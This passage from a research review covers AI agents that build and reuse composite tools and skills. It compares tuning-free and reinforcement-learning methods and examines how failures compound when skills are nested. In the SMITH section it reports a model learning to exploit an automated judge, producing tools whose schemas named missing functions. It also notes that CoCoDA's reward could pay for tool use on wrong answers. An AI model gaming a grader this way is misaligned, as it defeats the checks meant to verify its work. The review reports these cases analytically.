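Here *N* is the number of traces, *f* is the number of traces that contain the sequence, and τ is a threshold the researchers choose. All the tools in a sequence must belong to the same phase, such as exploring the database, and AgentSM leaves out tools that the agent uses in several phases. It also limits the length of a sequence, since otherwise everything might end up in one giant tool. A language model writes only the new tool's name and description.

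Suppose the software team has 50 traces of questions about projects, and `list_issues` comes right after `list_commits` in 35 of them. The sequence has a support of 35/50 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the method would merge the two tools into one, such as `project_activity(repo, since)`, which returns both lists.

This saves a turn, but it's much less useful than `contributor_report`. The billing trace has twelve calls to `get_user`, while a trace for a project with five contributors has five, so the full sequences don't match, and counting exact sequences can't show that the calls form a loop. The merged tool would also put both full lists into the model's context. And if agents routinely call `list_issues` when the question is only about commits, the merged tool will make that unnecessary call every time.

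On 75 questions from Spider 2.0 Lite, a test with large business databases, AgentSM answered 52.0% correctly and took 16.0 steps per question. Without composite tools, it answered 16.2% correctly and took 20.8 steps. This drop in accuracy is surprisingly large, since composite tools mostly save steps. Biswal and colleagues point out that agents with longer traces more often hit the step limit before they finish. But a plain coding agent with neither composite tools nor stored traces scored 24.7% on the full test, so the version without composite tools may have had other problems.

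In the 75-question comparison, the composite tools reduced input from 398,000 to 352,000 tokens per question. But on the full test, AgentSM used more input than the plain agent, about 300,000 tokens per question compared with about 200,000, probably because it also reads stored traces from earlier questions.

### Code or written instructions

An agent can also save a procedure as text for a model to follow. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (Lei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms directly. Its method, ARISE, has an agent attempt a set of training problems and keeps the traces with correct answers. A model labels each step with the kind of reasoning involved, such as checking an alibi, and groups similar steps. It then writes a general procedure in plain English for each of the most common kinds. The library holds at most five procedures for each type of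 problem.

The agent calls such a procedure by name, like a tool. A language model then reads the full procedure and the problem, without seeing the agent's earlier work, and returns a result. Lei and colleagues compared this method with having the agent read the same text in its own context, and with Python versions of the same procedures. They tested two models on five types of problem: solving murder mysteries, working out where a character believes an object is, assigning people to jobs, applying basketball contract rules, and planning meetings. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

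| What the agent could use | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No saved procedures | 38.8 | 68.2 |
| Procedures as text in its own context | 51.8 | 66.1 |
| Procedures as Python functions | 48.3 | 69.8 |
| Procedures followed by a separate model call | 67.4 | 77.7 |

The Python versions scored lower than the separate model calls in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem type. The exception was Gemini on the basketball rules, where Python scored 72.7% and the model calls 71.2%.

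The likely reason is that the Python functions had to interpret text. Each one received the whole problem and a short phrase describing what to focus on, then searched the problem for keywords and patterns. A function like this can find every sentence that contains the word "alibi", but it can't determine whether a witness's story contradicts an alibi. Even planning a meeting was difficult, because the function first had to extract everyone's times from the text. LATM avoided this by having the model read the request and pass the times to the function.

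These results don't show that instructions are generally better than code. The same instructions did worse in all ten cases when the agent read them in its own context, and with Gemini they did worse on average than no instructions at all. A separate call seems to help because the model can concentrate on one procedure. The content of the procedures also matters, since Gemini's average in a repeat of the test fell from 78.4% to 67.7% when Lei and colleagues kept the separate calls but replaced the procedures with a generic instruction.

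For DeepSeek-V3, the text and Python versions ran through a different provider from the separate calls, which may have affected the scores. The separate calls also cost more. With Gemini, ARISE averaged $3.63 per problem type, including the cost of learning the procedures, compared with $1.03 for the agent without saved procedures.

None of this is a problem for `contributor_report`, which doesn't need to interpret text because it receives data in named fields and only has to match IDs and count. But a count of commits can't show which contributors did the most important work. For that question, a written procedure could tell a model to read the descriptions of the largest changes and ignore automatic updates. The best skill would probably use code to collect the commits and a model to judge them.

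Code is also easier to check than written lessons. In Li's survey, systems that save code usually test it by running it, while those that save written lessons can check them only indirectly, by seeing whether the agent does better later. But Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* that code needs the usual software upkeep, such as tracking versions and the other programs it depends on. When a skill mixes code and text, the two can also stop agreeing if someone changes only one of them.

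### The SKILL.md folder

Many products now store skills in a format that allows this mix. According to Agent Skills, the project that maintains the format, Anthropic originally developed it and then released it as an open standard. A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which contains a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill for the billing question might look like this:

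```
contributor-report/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── contributor_report.py
└── references/
    └── automated-accounts.md
```

And its `SKILL.md` might say:

```markdown
---
name: contributor-report
description: Reports who contributed to a project and how much.
---
1. Run scripts/contributor_report.py with the project and start date.
2. Check the names against references/automated-accounts.md.
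   List automated accounts separately.
3. If the script fails on a deleted account, make the calls
   one at a time and skip that account.
```

The script does the counting, and the instructions cover the steps that need judgment, including what to do when the script fails. The script is a composite tool in the sense used here if the harness lets it call `list_commits` and the other given tools.

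Agents load these folders in three stages. At the start they read only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, they read the full instructions. They open the other files or run the scripts only if they need them. If an agent has 40 skills, with 50 tokens of description and 1,500 tokens of instructions each, it reads 2,000 tokens at the start instead of about 60,000. But if a skill's description is vague, the agent may never read its instructions.

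People write many of these folders. Zhou and colleagues list one public platform with more than 700,000 skills and another with more than 300,000. Agents can also write skills from their own traces, and Li describes several systems from 2026 that do this. Some of these systems have a model grade each new skill against a list of criteria, and others keep a skill only if it improves results on held-out tasks. The format doesn't require any test, so a folder can be valid even if its script fails when an agent runs it.

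## Training a model to make and reuse its own tools

The methods described so far for saving tools all rely on prompts, so their results depend on how well a model follows instructions. Training could make models save and reuse tools more reliably. Toolformer and ToolLLM trained models only to call tools that people had supplied, and HyperTool discards its programs after each task. Since late 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to write tools or skills and reuse them.

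### Why a reward for the present task isn't enough

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for completing the current task, but a saved tool is useful in later tasks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question about the billing project. In two of them it writes `contributor_report`, with the project and the date as inputs. In the other six it writes a script with "billing" and the date typed in. If all eight answers are right, each attempt gets a reward of 1. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average, and here the rewards all equal the average, so training doesn't make either kind of code more likely. If the general function fails more often because it's harder to write, training will make the model less likely to write it.

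To reward the general function, training has to include some later use of it, or at least an estimate of how useful it will be.

### SAGE: rewarding a function when the next task uses it

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, used a method they call SAGE to train a model on pairs of related tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps that LIBRA's developers also used, which provides 457 tools. Its 750 tasks come in groups of three with similar instructions, so a function written for one task should help with the other two. A program checks the state of the apps at the end of each task and gives a score from 0 to 1.

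SAGE's agent usually writes a function and immediately calls it. If the function runs without an error, the software saves it. One such function logs in to Spotify. It gets the user's stored passwords from one given tool, picks out the Spotify password and passes it to another given tool, so it's a composite tool. The agent's instructions are to write functions that take inputs instead of using fixed values. They also forbid functions that call other saved functions, so every tool has depth 1.

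The training has two stages:

1. **Fine-tuning on expert traces.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked through groups of training tasks and reused its own functions as it went. The researchers kept a group only if at least the first two tasks succeeded, because a failure on the second often meant that a function from the first was bad. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on the resulting 1,129 examples.
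2. **Reinforcement learning on pairs.** The model attempts one task with an empty library, then a second task from the same group with the functions it has just saved.

The rewards for the two tasks are

*R*₁ = *r*₁ + *s*₁·*s*₂·*u*

*R*₂ = *r*₂ + *s*₂·*u*

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two tasks' scores from AppWorld's checks. *s*₁ and *s*₂ are each 1 if the corresponding task succeeded completely and 0 otherwise. *u* is 1 if the second task used a function from the first. The table shows an example in which the first task is about the billing project and the second is about payments.

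| What happens | *R*₁ | *R*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed, and the second uses the saved function | 2 | 2 |
| Both succeed, but the second starts from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| The first succeeds, and the second uses the function but passes only 60% of its checks | 1 | 0.6 |

In the example with eight attempts, suppose that only the two general functions are successfully reused on the payments question. The two attempts that produced them now earn 2, and the other six earn 1. Those two rewards are above the average of 1.25, so the model learns to write the general function.

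The bonus is the same however much work the saved function does, whether it only logs in or completes the whole task.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on 168 new tasks. "Full groups" are groups in which the agent completed all three tasks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Tasks completed | Full groups | Steps | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to save functions | 30.7% | 19.6% | 13.4 | 2,988 |
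| Fine-tuning only | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| Fine-tuning, then SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| Reinforcement learning without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning without a library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |

SAGE completed more tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning without a library, and wrote 59% fewer tokens. But most of that reduction didn't come from the library. The model in the last row had no library and wrote even fewer tokens than SAGE, probably because it had learned a concise style from Claude's traces.

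A better way to measure the library's effect is to remove it from the finished SAGE model. Without it, the model completed 71.4% of the tasks and 54.8% of the full groups, in 16.0 steps and 1,937 tokens. The library therefore barely changed how many tasks the model completed, but it made success more consistent within a group and cut steps and written tokens by about a quarter. The token counts exclude the tokens the model read, which include the saved functions.

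In one group of tasks, the first was to text the user's parents and siblings who had no account with Venmo, a payment app. The trained model wrote five functions to do this. Two logged in to the phone and Venmo apps, and the other three found contacts, checked for accounts and sent messages. The second task was the same but for siblings and roommates, and the model solved it by calling those five functions.

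Without the bonus for reuse, when the researchers rewarded only the ordinary scores, full groups fell from 60.7% to 55.4%. Replacing it with a bonus for completing both tasks, with or without reuse, gave 56.6%. Training on all three tasks in a row also did worse, at 54.8%. By the third task, the eight attempts have built up different libraries, which makes it less fair to compare their rewards.

The expert traces mattered even more. When reinforcement learning started directly from the original model, the trained model completed only 25.6% of the full groups. It completed 53.6% when it learned from its own successful traces instead of Claude's.

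AppWorld also makes it unusually easy to find the right function. In the main test, the agent received only functions from the same group of tasks. It did about as well (60.1%) when it found functions by searching for earlier tasks with similar wording, but tasks in the same group have almost identical wording. When it searched the functions themselves, it scored 56.0%.

### SMITH: writing a tool the model can call

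SAGE tests a function on only one later task, so a narrow function can pass by luck. SMITH tests each new tool on 16 questions during training. It was developed by Tam and colleagues, who also did the reruns of LATM, CRAFT and TroVE described earlier. SMITH gives a model equal numbers of two kinds of exercise.

In a *build* exercise, the model sees four questions with answers and writes a Python function and its schema. A recent copy of the same model then tries to answer 16 other questions with the tool. The copy sees only the schema, so an unclear schema costs points even if the code is right. The main reward is

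*r* = (questions answered correctly through the tool) / 16 + *f*

where *f* is 0.5 if the names and inputs in the schema match those in the code. A correct answer doesn't count if the copy worked it out without the tool. A language model also judges the quality of the tool, and its score is a separate reward.

The four examples are easy and the 16 test questions are hard. For example, a function that solves only quadratic equations might fit the examples but fail on an equation with a fifth power. When the researchers tested each tool on one question instead of 16, the final model's score on new types of puzzle fell from 78.3% to 73.9%, but its score on large tables rose from 40.4% to 46.8%.

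In a *use* exercise, the model sees the schemas of up to three tools, one of them relevant, and has to answer a question. A correct answer earns 1.76 points if it takes one turn and 0.6 if it takes all five allowed, so the model learns to call the tool promptly.

During training, SMITH keeps up to 20 tools per type of puzzle for exercises in using tools. It keeps no library for testing, so the trained model sees a few examples of each new type of problem, writes one tool and applies it to all the test questions of that type. The model retains the ability to write tools in its weights.

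Tam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 13 types of reasoning puzzle. On ten new types, the trained model answered 79.9% of questions correctly and wrote about 100 tokens per question. The original model, without tools, answered 55.7% correctly and wrote about 3,200 tokens per question.

The trained model's tools also worked for other models. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 76.6% across all the tests when it used them, compared with 70.2% when it wrote its own, which it had not been trained to do. Training also helped with tools that people had made. On the fourth version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43.3% to 55.8%.

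Most of SMITH's tools are new Python code, but in the test on photographs the model had to combine three given tools: one that finds objects, one that answers a question about a picture and one that crops it. Without any training on pictures, the trained model answered 42.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 35.0% for the best tuning-free method. But for this test it wrote ten candidate tools and kept the one that did best on 100 questions with known answers.

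In an early version of the training, the share of new tools whose schema didn't match their code rose from 2.6% after five steps to 23.9% one step later. Tam and colleagues traced this to the judge, which gave high marks to code divided into several helper functions. The model wrote more and more code in that style, until the function named in the schema often didn't exist. The automatic check gave such a tool zero, but the judge's rules only halved its score. The researchers changed the judge's rules to give zero as well.

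### CoCoDA: growing a graph of composite tools

Tools in SMITH stand alone, and those in SAGE can't call other saved tools. *CoCoDA* (Yu, Li and Zhao, 2026) trains a small model while building a library in which composite tools can call other tools. The library is a graph with an arrow from each tool to the tools it calls. The graph can't contain loops, because two tools that called each other might never finish.

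When the small model solves a problem, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, uses the successful trace to propose composite tools that combine some of its steps. The software accepts a proposal if it creates no loop and passes checks on what the tool needs and returns. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the small model to use the growing library.

The reward favors composite tools according to how many calls they save:

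*R* = (score on the problem) + λ · Σ (*flat*(*t*) − 1)

The sum covers every tool call *t* in the attempt. *flat*(*t*) is the number of basic tool calls that *t* expands into, and λ is a weight. A call to a basic tool has a *flat* value of 1, so it earns no bonus. A call to a composite tool that makes three basic calls earns 2λ, and a call to a tool that runs that composite tool twice expands into six basic calls and earns 5λ.

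Yu and colleagues' formula rewards a model for using a composite tool even when the problem doesn't need it, and even when the answer is wrong. They argue that a model can't inflate its reward by adding calls, because extra calls to basic tools add nothing, but this holds only for basic tools. SAGE avoids rewarding tool use in wrong answers by giving a bonus only for successful tasks.

To find a tool, CoCoDA first rules out those whose input and output types don't fit, which ordinary code can do without using tokens. The model then reads descriptions of the remaining tools, checks the conditions under which the best candidates work, and compares examples only for the last few. With 1,600 tools, putting every tool's full record in the prompt would use about 11 times as many tokens.

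The library grew quickly for about 150 training steps and then leveled off. With Qwen3-4B as the small model, CoCoDA scored 92.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 59.4% on MATH, compared with 87.8% and 54.1% for the same model without tools or training. Replacing the graph with a flat list of tools lowered the average across six tests by 3.5 points, and removing the bonus lowered it by 1.4. These tests involve only math, tables and short programs, not outside services.

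### Training with written skills

Three other methods train a model together with a library of written advice instead of code, but they address problems that occur with any library, such as how to choose a skill and when to delete one. All three use ALFWorld, the text game about household chores.

In *Skill1*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one model to search the library, choose a skill, follow it and write a new one. They can't measure how much a new skill will help later, so they estimate it. For each skill, they keep a running average of success on the tasks for which the search found it. The reward for writing a new skill is the result of the current attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the highest average among the skills found. A success earns 0.3 if that average is 0.7, but only 0.05 if it is 0.95. This encourages the model to write new skills where the library is weak.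 But the formula doesn't depend on what the new skill contains, so a clear skill and a vague one written after the same attempt earn the same reward. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B completed 97.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.9% without a library. It still completed 94.9% when the researchers removed only the reward for writing skills.

*SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds links between skills. A link can mean that one skill has to come before another, that one makes another more effective, or that the two often appear together in successful attempts. The agent gets a short list of skills in a workable order, such as finding an object before heating it. The software strengthens links that lead to success and lets the others weaken. A larger model, OpenAI's o3, writes the skills, merges similar ones and splits those that are too broad. Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.1% of the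 ALFWorld tasks with the graph and 89.9% without it. In a simulated shop, it completed 84.4% of tasks with the graph and 72.7% without it. However, keeping the graph but removing the search that follows its links lowered the ALFWorld score to 59.4%, far below the score with no graph. This makes it hard to tell how much the links help.

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents TrackRL, a method for deciding which skills to keep. GRPO already has the model attempt each task several times, so TrackRL randomly withholds each skill from some of those attempts. Suppose that four of five attempts with a skill succeed, and one of three without it. The skill's estimated benefit on that task is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. TrackRL averages this over many tasks and gives recent ones more weight. It removes a skill if the benefit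 is clearly negative, and retires it if there's no benefit because the model now succeeds without it. A separate model writes the skills from failed attempts, so it can rewrite a retired skill if the trained model starts to fail without it. TrackRL keeps new skills until it has enough evidence to judge them. Zhu and colleagues report better results than two earlier methods on ALFWorld and AppWorld, both with and without the library at test time. The skills don't have to be text for this method to work, so it could also show whether `contributor_report` is worth keeping.

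### Trained and tuning-free tool making compared

SAGE, SMITH and CoCoDA each allow a comparison on the same starting model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks, with each paper's best result for tuning-free tool making.

| Test and starting model | Untrained, no saved tools | Untrained, makes tools | Trained, no saved tools | Trained, with self-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
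| AppWorld, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.2 | 30.7 | 69.2 | 72.0 (SAGE) |
| New types of puzzle, Qwen3-4B | 55.7 | 76.5 (CRAFT) | 63.2 | 79.9 (SMITH) |
| School math, Qwen3-4B | 87.8 | 72.4 (TroVE) | 91.1 | 92.6 (CoCoDA) |
| Table questions, Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 27.6 (TroVE) | 46.7 | 46.8 (CoCoDA) |
| Short Python programs, Qwen3-4B | 67.0 | 56.1 (TroVE) | 72.3 | 73.4 (CoCoDA) |

Trained tool making beat tuning-free tool making on every test. But on AppWorld and the three CoCoDA tests, training without saved tools did almost as well, so most of the improvement there seems to come from training rather than from the tools. For the CoCoDA tests, the model without saved tools was trained with ReTool, which teaches a model to write and run new code for each question. With Qwen3-4B, CoCoDA beat ReTool by an average of only 0.9 points across all six of CoCoDA's tests.

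The CoCoDA comparison is also unfair to TroVE because CoCoDA's tools came from a model with 32 billion weights, while the small model wrote TroVE's.

SMITH is the main exception. It beat ReTool by 17 points on new types of puzzle, but ReTool did better on the types both had trained on, scoring 92.2% against 85.2%. Learning to write a general tool seems to carry over to new problems better than learning to write code for each question. SMITH's lead over CRAFT, which needs no training, was much smaller. CRAFT did better on games, arithmetic and algorithms, and SMITH led overall mostly because CRAFT scored only 27.4% on logic puzzles.

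None of these scores accounts for the resources used in training. SAGE needed 32 high-end GPUs and Claude's traces. Each Skill1 training step took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as a step of reinforcement learning without a library. Moving to a better model also requires repeating the training, whereas a prompt-based method can switch as soon as the model comes out.

There is little evidence on how well these methods work in new domains. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks that used two apps it hadn't seen in training, SAGE still outperformed reinforcement learning without a library, completing 50.1% of the tasks against 40.7%. However, these apps belong to the same simulated world and follow the same conventions as the others, and Wang and colleagues tested SAGE only on AppWorld. SMITH's results on tables and photographs are better evidence of transfer, although Qwen3-4B's accuracy on both was below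 50%.

Stronger models may also gain less from this training. SMITH raised Qwen3-4B's score on new types of puzzle by about 22 points over the same model writing tools without training. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.5 points over the untrained model, from 72.2% to 81.7%. The largest model any of these groups trained had 32 billion weights and came out in 2024. Today's leading models write far better code, and the SAGE, SMITH and CoCoDA papers don't test how well such a model would do if simply prompted to save general functions.

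## How deeply to combine: one level or tools built on tools

A composite tool can call only given tools, as `contributor_report` does (depth 1), or it can also call other composite tools, as `team_digest` does (depth 2). Building tools on other tools helped DreamCoder a lot, but a mistake in one tool can then break every tool that depends on it. SkillCraft compared the two designs on the same tasks, using leading models from late 2025.

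### How SkillCraft works

SkillCraft has 126 tasks in 21 families, on subjects such as cocktails, weather and DNA. Each task repeats the same work for several items, so a saved tool can be useful within a single task. The 63 easy tasks have three items and need three tool calls per item, the 42 medium tasks have four of each, and the 21 hard tasks have five of each. Chen and colleagues adapted five of the families from existing tests and wrote the others, mostly around public web services.

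In one of the hard tasks, which is a lot like the billing question, the agent has to analyze five projects on the code-hosting site GitLab. For each project it fetches the details, contributors, recent commits, branches and issues, then calculates an activity score.

The agent manages its library with four operations:

- `save_skill` stores a Python program with a name, a description and a list of inputs.
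- `list_skills` shows which skills the library contains.
- `get_skill` returns a skill's code.
- `execute_skill` runs a skill on new inputs.

The agent is supposed to look for a suitable skill first. If there isn't one, or if it fails, the agent works with the given tools and turns the successful sequence of calls into a new skill. The software checks skills at three points:

1. **Before saving.** It rejects code with syntax errors and shows the model where they are.
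2. **When a skill crashes.** It returns the error message and the inputs, so the model can correct the code.
3. **After a run.** It rejects a skill if more than half of the fields in its output are empty, zero or "Unknown".

The last check is crude. A skill passes even if one of four fields is empty, and a correct report on an inactive project could fail because most of its counts are zero.

Handwritten rules score each task, and the agent succeeds if it gets at least 90% of the points. The researchers also recorded how often skills ran successfully, how many times the agent used each one, and how many tokens, turns and tool calls each task took.

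### Results with one level

In the main test, skills could call only given tools. Chen and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Success without skills | Success with skills | Change in tokens | Skill runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 44% | 44% | −42% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 69% | −49% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 80% | −30% | 62% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 86% | −39% | 91% |
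| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 92% | −54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 90% | −79% | 84% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 93% | 94% | −11% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94% | 96% | −71% | 81% |

GPT-5.2 solved only five more tasks with skills, but its average cost per task fell from $1.77 to $0.43. MiniMax-M2.1 saved little because even without skills it used only 0.42 million tokens per task, about a third as many as GPT-5.2.

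The token savings are averages over the tasks that a model solved both with and without skills, which for Kimi-K2-Thinking is fewer than half of the tasks. Tokens used on failed tasks therefore don't reduce the reported savings. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried three times to write a skill for a menu of five cocktails, but each version had a syntax error, and it failed the task after using 1.14 million tokens. Claude wrote one working skill for the same task, ran it five times and finished using 213,000 tokens.

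Claude was also better at judging when a skill was worth writing. On an easy task about three cat breeds, it made the nine calls directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a skill that left out two of the three kinds of information about each breed, then needed eight extra calls to repair the results. Both models passed, but DeepSeek used twice as many tokens.

Much of the saving comes from making the calls in code, even if the code isn't kept for reuse. Chen and colleagues tested this on 48 of the tasks by having agents write scripts with all the values typed in and discard each script after use.

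| How the agent worked | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: success | Tokens | GPT-5.2: success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 98% | 1.72M | 94% | 1.18M |
| Saved skills | 90% | 0.34M | 90% | 0.26M |
| Single-use scripts | 96% | 0.16M | 85% | 0.06M |

The scripts used the fewest tokens, because the agent didn't have to design inputs for later use. Saved skills also reduced the number of tasks both models completed here, by four for Claude and two for GPT-5.2. The two models' small improvements on the full test are therefore weak evidence that skills make strong models more accurate.

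### Reusing skills on other tasks and by other models

Chen and colleagues tested whether skills work at other levels of difficulty by copying an agent's skills from one level to another within the same family of tasks. The agent could use the copied skills but not change them.

| Model | Where the skills came from | Where the agent used them | Success without | Success with | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
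| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | 95% | 100% | −19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | 95% | 95% | −35% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Hard tasks | Hard tasks | 95% | 95% | −76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | 76% | 90% | −41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | 87% | 95% | −35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard tasks | Hard tasks | 76% | 100% | −42% |

At least 97% of the skill runs succeeded in every case. But each family has only one hard task, so reusing hard-task skills on hard tasks meant repeating the same task. The other rows are better evidence of transfer, and they show smaller savings for Claude. Claude averaged 0.44 million tokens when it wrote its own skills during the hard tasks. It averaged 1.56 million with skills from the easy tasks, probably because many of those skills made only three of the five calls each item needed.

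The researchers also tested four models, Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax, on eight hard tasks. Each model wrote a set of skills, and all four then used every set. With Claude's skills, each model solved all eight tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens than without skills. With MiniMax's skills, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher than without skills. MiniMax's skills had run successfully 100% of the time in the main test, so a skill can evidently run without errors and still save little work.

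Chen and colleagues conclude that the model that makes a skill matters more than the model that uses it. But the model using it matters too, since Claude saved 69% of its tokens with Gemini's skills, while Gemini itself saved only 15%. Eight tasks are also too few to rank the models precisely. Still, the results support having a strong model write tools for cheaper ones, as LATM and SkillWeaver did.

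### What happened when skills could call other skills

In another version of the test, skills could call other skills, up to ten levels deep. This didn't help either of the two strongest models.

| Model | Measure | No skills | One level | Nested skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Success | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tokens per task | 1.23M | 0.26M | 0.60M |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Success | 94% | 96% | 96% |
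| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Tokens per task | 1.36M | 0.40M | 0.63M |

With nested skills, GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks than it did with no skills. Claude's success rate stayed the same, but it used over 50% more tokens than with one level. DeepSeek-V3.2's token use also rose, from 0.53 million to 0.68 million. All three models still used far fewer tokens than without skills.

One of the failures came from a task to write encyclopedia entries for several dog breeds. The agent built three layers of skills, which look roughly like this when simplified:

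```python
def get_breed_profile(breed):             # depth 1
    d = breed_info(breed)                 # a given tool
    return {"name": d["name"], "temperament": d["temperament"]}

def analyze_breed_complete(breed):        # depth 2
    p = get_breed_profile(breed)
    return {"name": p["name"], "traits": p["temperament"].split(",")}

def compile_breed_encyclopedia(breeds):   # depth 3
    return [analyze_breed_complete(b) for b in breeds]
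```

For some rare breeds, the service has no information about temperament and returns an empty value. `get_breed_profile` passes this on without an error. `analyze_breed_complete` then crashes when it tries to split the empty value into traits. `compile_breed_encyclopedia` crashes too, so the agent loses the entries for all the breeds, including those with complete data.

If the agent had called `analyze_breed_complete` once for each breed, it would have lost only one entry, which it could have written by hand. The code could also have avoided the problem by treating an empty temperament as an empty list, or by skipping any breed that caused an error. Similarly, one deleted account on one project would make `contributor_report` fail, and `team_digest` would then fail for every project the team owns.

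A bug like this can stay hidden until the agent has built several other skills on top of the faulty one. The agent then has to trace the error down through each layer, which Chen and colleagues say often takes more effort than making the calls again one by one. They also found that the success rate for skill runs in the nested version was often 95% to 99%, even though fewer tasks succeeded. Some skills probably ran without an error but returned incomplete data.

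### How failures add up

Suppose every composite tool makes three calls to the level below, and each call succeeds 98% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that *n* calls all succeed is 0.98ⁿ.

| Depth | Calls to given tools | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 9 | 83% |
| 3 | 27 | 58% |
| 4 | 81 | 19% |

For a tool with 27 calls to work 95% of the time, each call would have to work 99.8% of the time.

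Making 27 separate calls gives the same 58% chance that all succeed, so depth doesn't directly lower the success rate. But an agent making separate calls sees each error and may be able to fix it. If it fixes half of the errors, each call is in effect 99% reliable, and the chance of finishing all 27 rises to 76%. A nested tool can recover only from errors that its code handles.

Agents also don't always recover from errors they could see. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, notes that agents often get most individual calls right but fail the whole task. It also reports that as tasks get longer, the chance of an error-free run falls faster than it would if the error rate were constant. One possible reason is that agents have trouble noticing and undoing early mistakes.

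The calculation also assumes that calls fail independently. That is reasonable for occasional network errors, but not for a fault in a tool that many other tools use. Suppose all 27 calls go through the same saved tool, and there is a 2% chance that a change to a website has broken it. Either all the calls work or none do, so the task succeeds 98% of the time rather than 58%.

A fault in a shared tool is harder to recover from than independent failures. If calls fail independently 2% of the time, two in a row fail only 0.04% of the time, so trying again nearly always works. If the shared tool is broken, trying again doesn't help, and every tool that depends on it fails too.

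Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, propose a way to find skills that are at risk from faults elsewhere in a library. Their software gives each skill a risk score based on its own problems, such as past failures or a missing check on its output. It then repeatedly updates the score:

new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it depends on

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much risk passes from a skill to those that depend on it. If α is 0.5, a skill with a risk of 0.1 that depends on one with a risk of 0.8 gets a score of 0.45. The software can then add a check to the dependent skill before it fails, even though that skill's own code is fine.

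### A web agent that benefits from nesting

Nesting worked better in a later study. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent whose skills can call any earlier skill, as long as this doesn't create a loop. The agent is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read screenshots, and GPT-4o writes the skills.

In one example, the simplest skills click on a piece of text or type into a labeled field. At depth 2, `search_and_filter` narrows down a shop's products. At depth 3, `checkout_cheapest_in_category` calls all three to buy the cheapest product of some type. At depth 4, `restock_pantry` runs that skill for each item on a shopping list.

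In each of five rounds, the agent attempted tasks and saved skills, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on its successful traces. By the last round, its skills had an average depth of 2.71 and a maximum depth of 5. The researchers also ran a version in which skills could use only basic browser actions.

| Test | Nested skills | One level only |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 42.7% | 36.4% |
| VisualWebArena, which requires understanding images | 36.3% | 30.5% |
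| Real websites of types not used in training | 43.5% | 36.1% |

The benefit of nesting depended on the rest of the system. When He and colleagues started from SkillWeaver's method and added their changes one at a time, nesting raised the WebArena score only from 31.9% to 34.0%. They added nesting before fine-tuning, so it may help more once the model has learned when to use each skill.

SCAFFOLD also has more safeguards than SkillCraft. GPT-4o writes a skill only when at least two successful traces follow the same pattern, and the skill must work on another example before it enters the library. Each skill has conditions that should be true before and after it runs, and a small model checks them every time. If the result is wrong, the software tries once more and then returns control to the agent with a note about the failure. The software also withdraws any skill that succeeded in fewer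 than 60% of its last 20 uses and has GPT-4o write a new version from recent traces.

With safeguards like these, the dog-breed failure might have affected only one entry. A check on `get_breed_profile` could have detected the missing temperament. Calling the tool again would have returned the same empty value, but the agent could then have written that entry itself.

Even with the checks, the agent used fewer tokens per successful WebArena task than SkillWeaver did on the same small model (79,000 compared with 118,000), because it needed fewer calls to the model that plans the steps.

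Some of the safeguards helped. The WebArena score fell from 42.7% to 39.0% when new skills didn't have to work on another example first, and to 38.1% when one successful trace was enough to write a skill. He and colleagues didn't test nested skills without the checks before and after each run, so it isn't clear how much those checks contributed. The system also used WebArena's official scoring to identify successful traces. When a model judged the traces instead, the score fell slightly, to 40.2%. Yu and colleagues likewise found that CoCoDA, which also trains a small model and validates new tools, did better with a graph of tools than with a flat list. SkillCraft's models were much stronger, but they had no training in using nested skills, and their skills went through weaker checks. None of the three studies tests nesting with the frontier models of late 2026.

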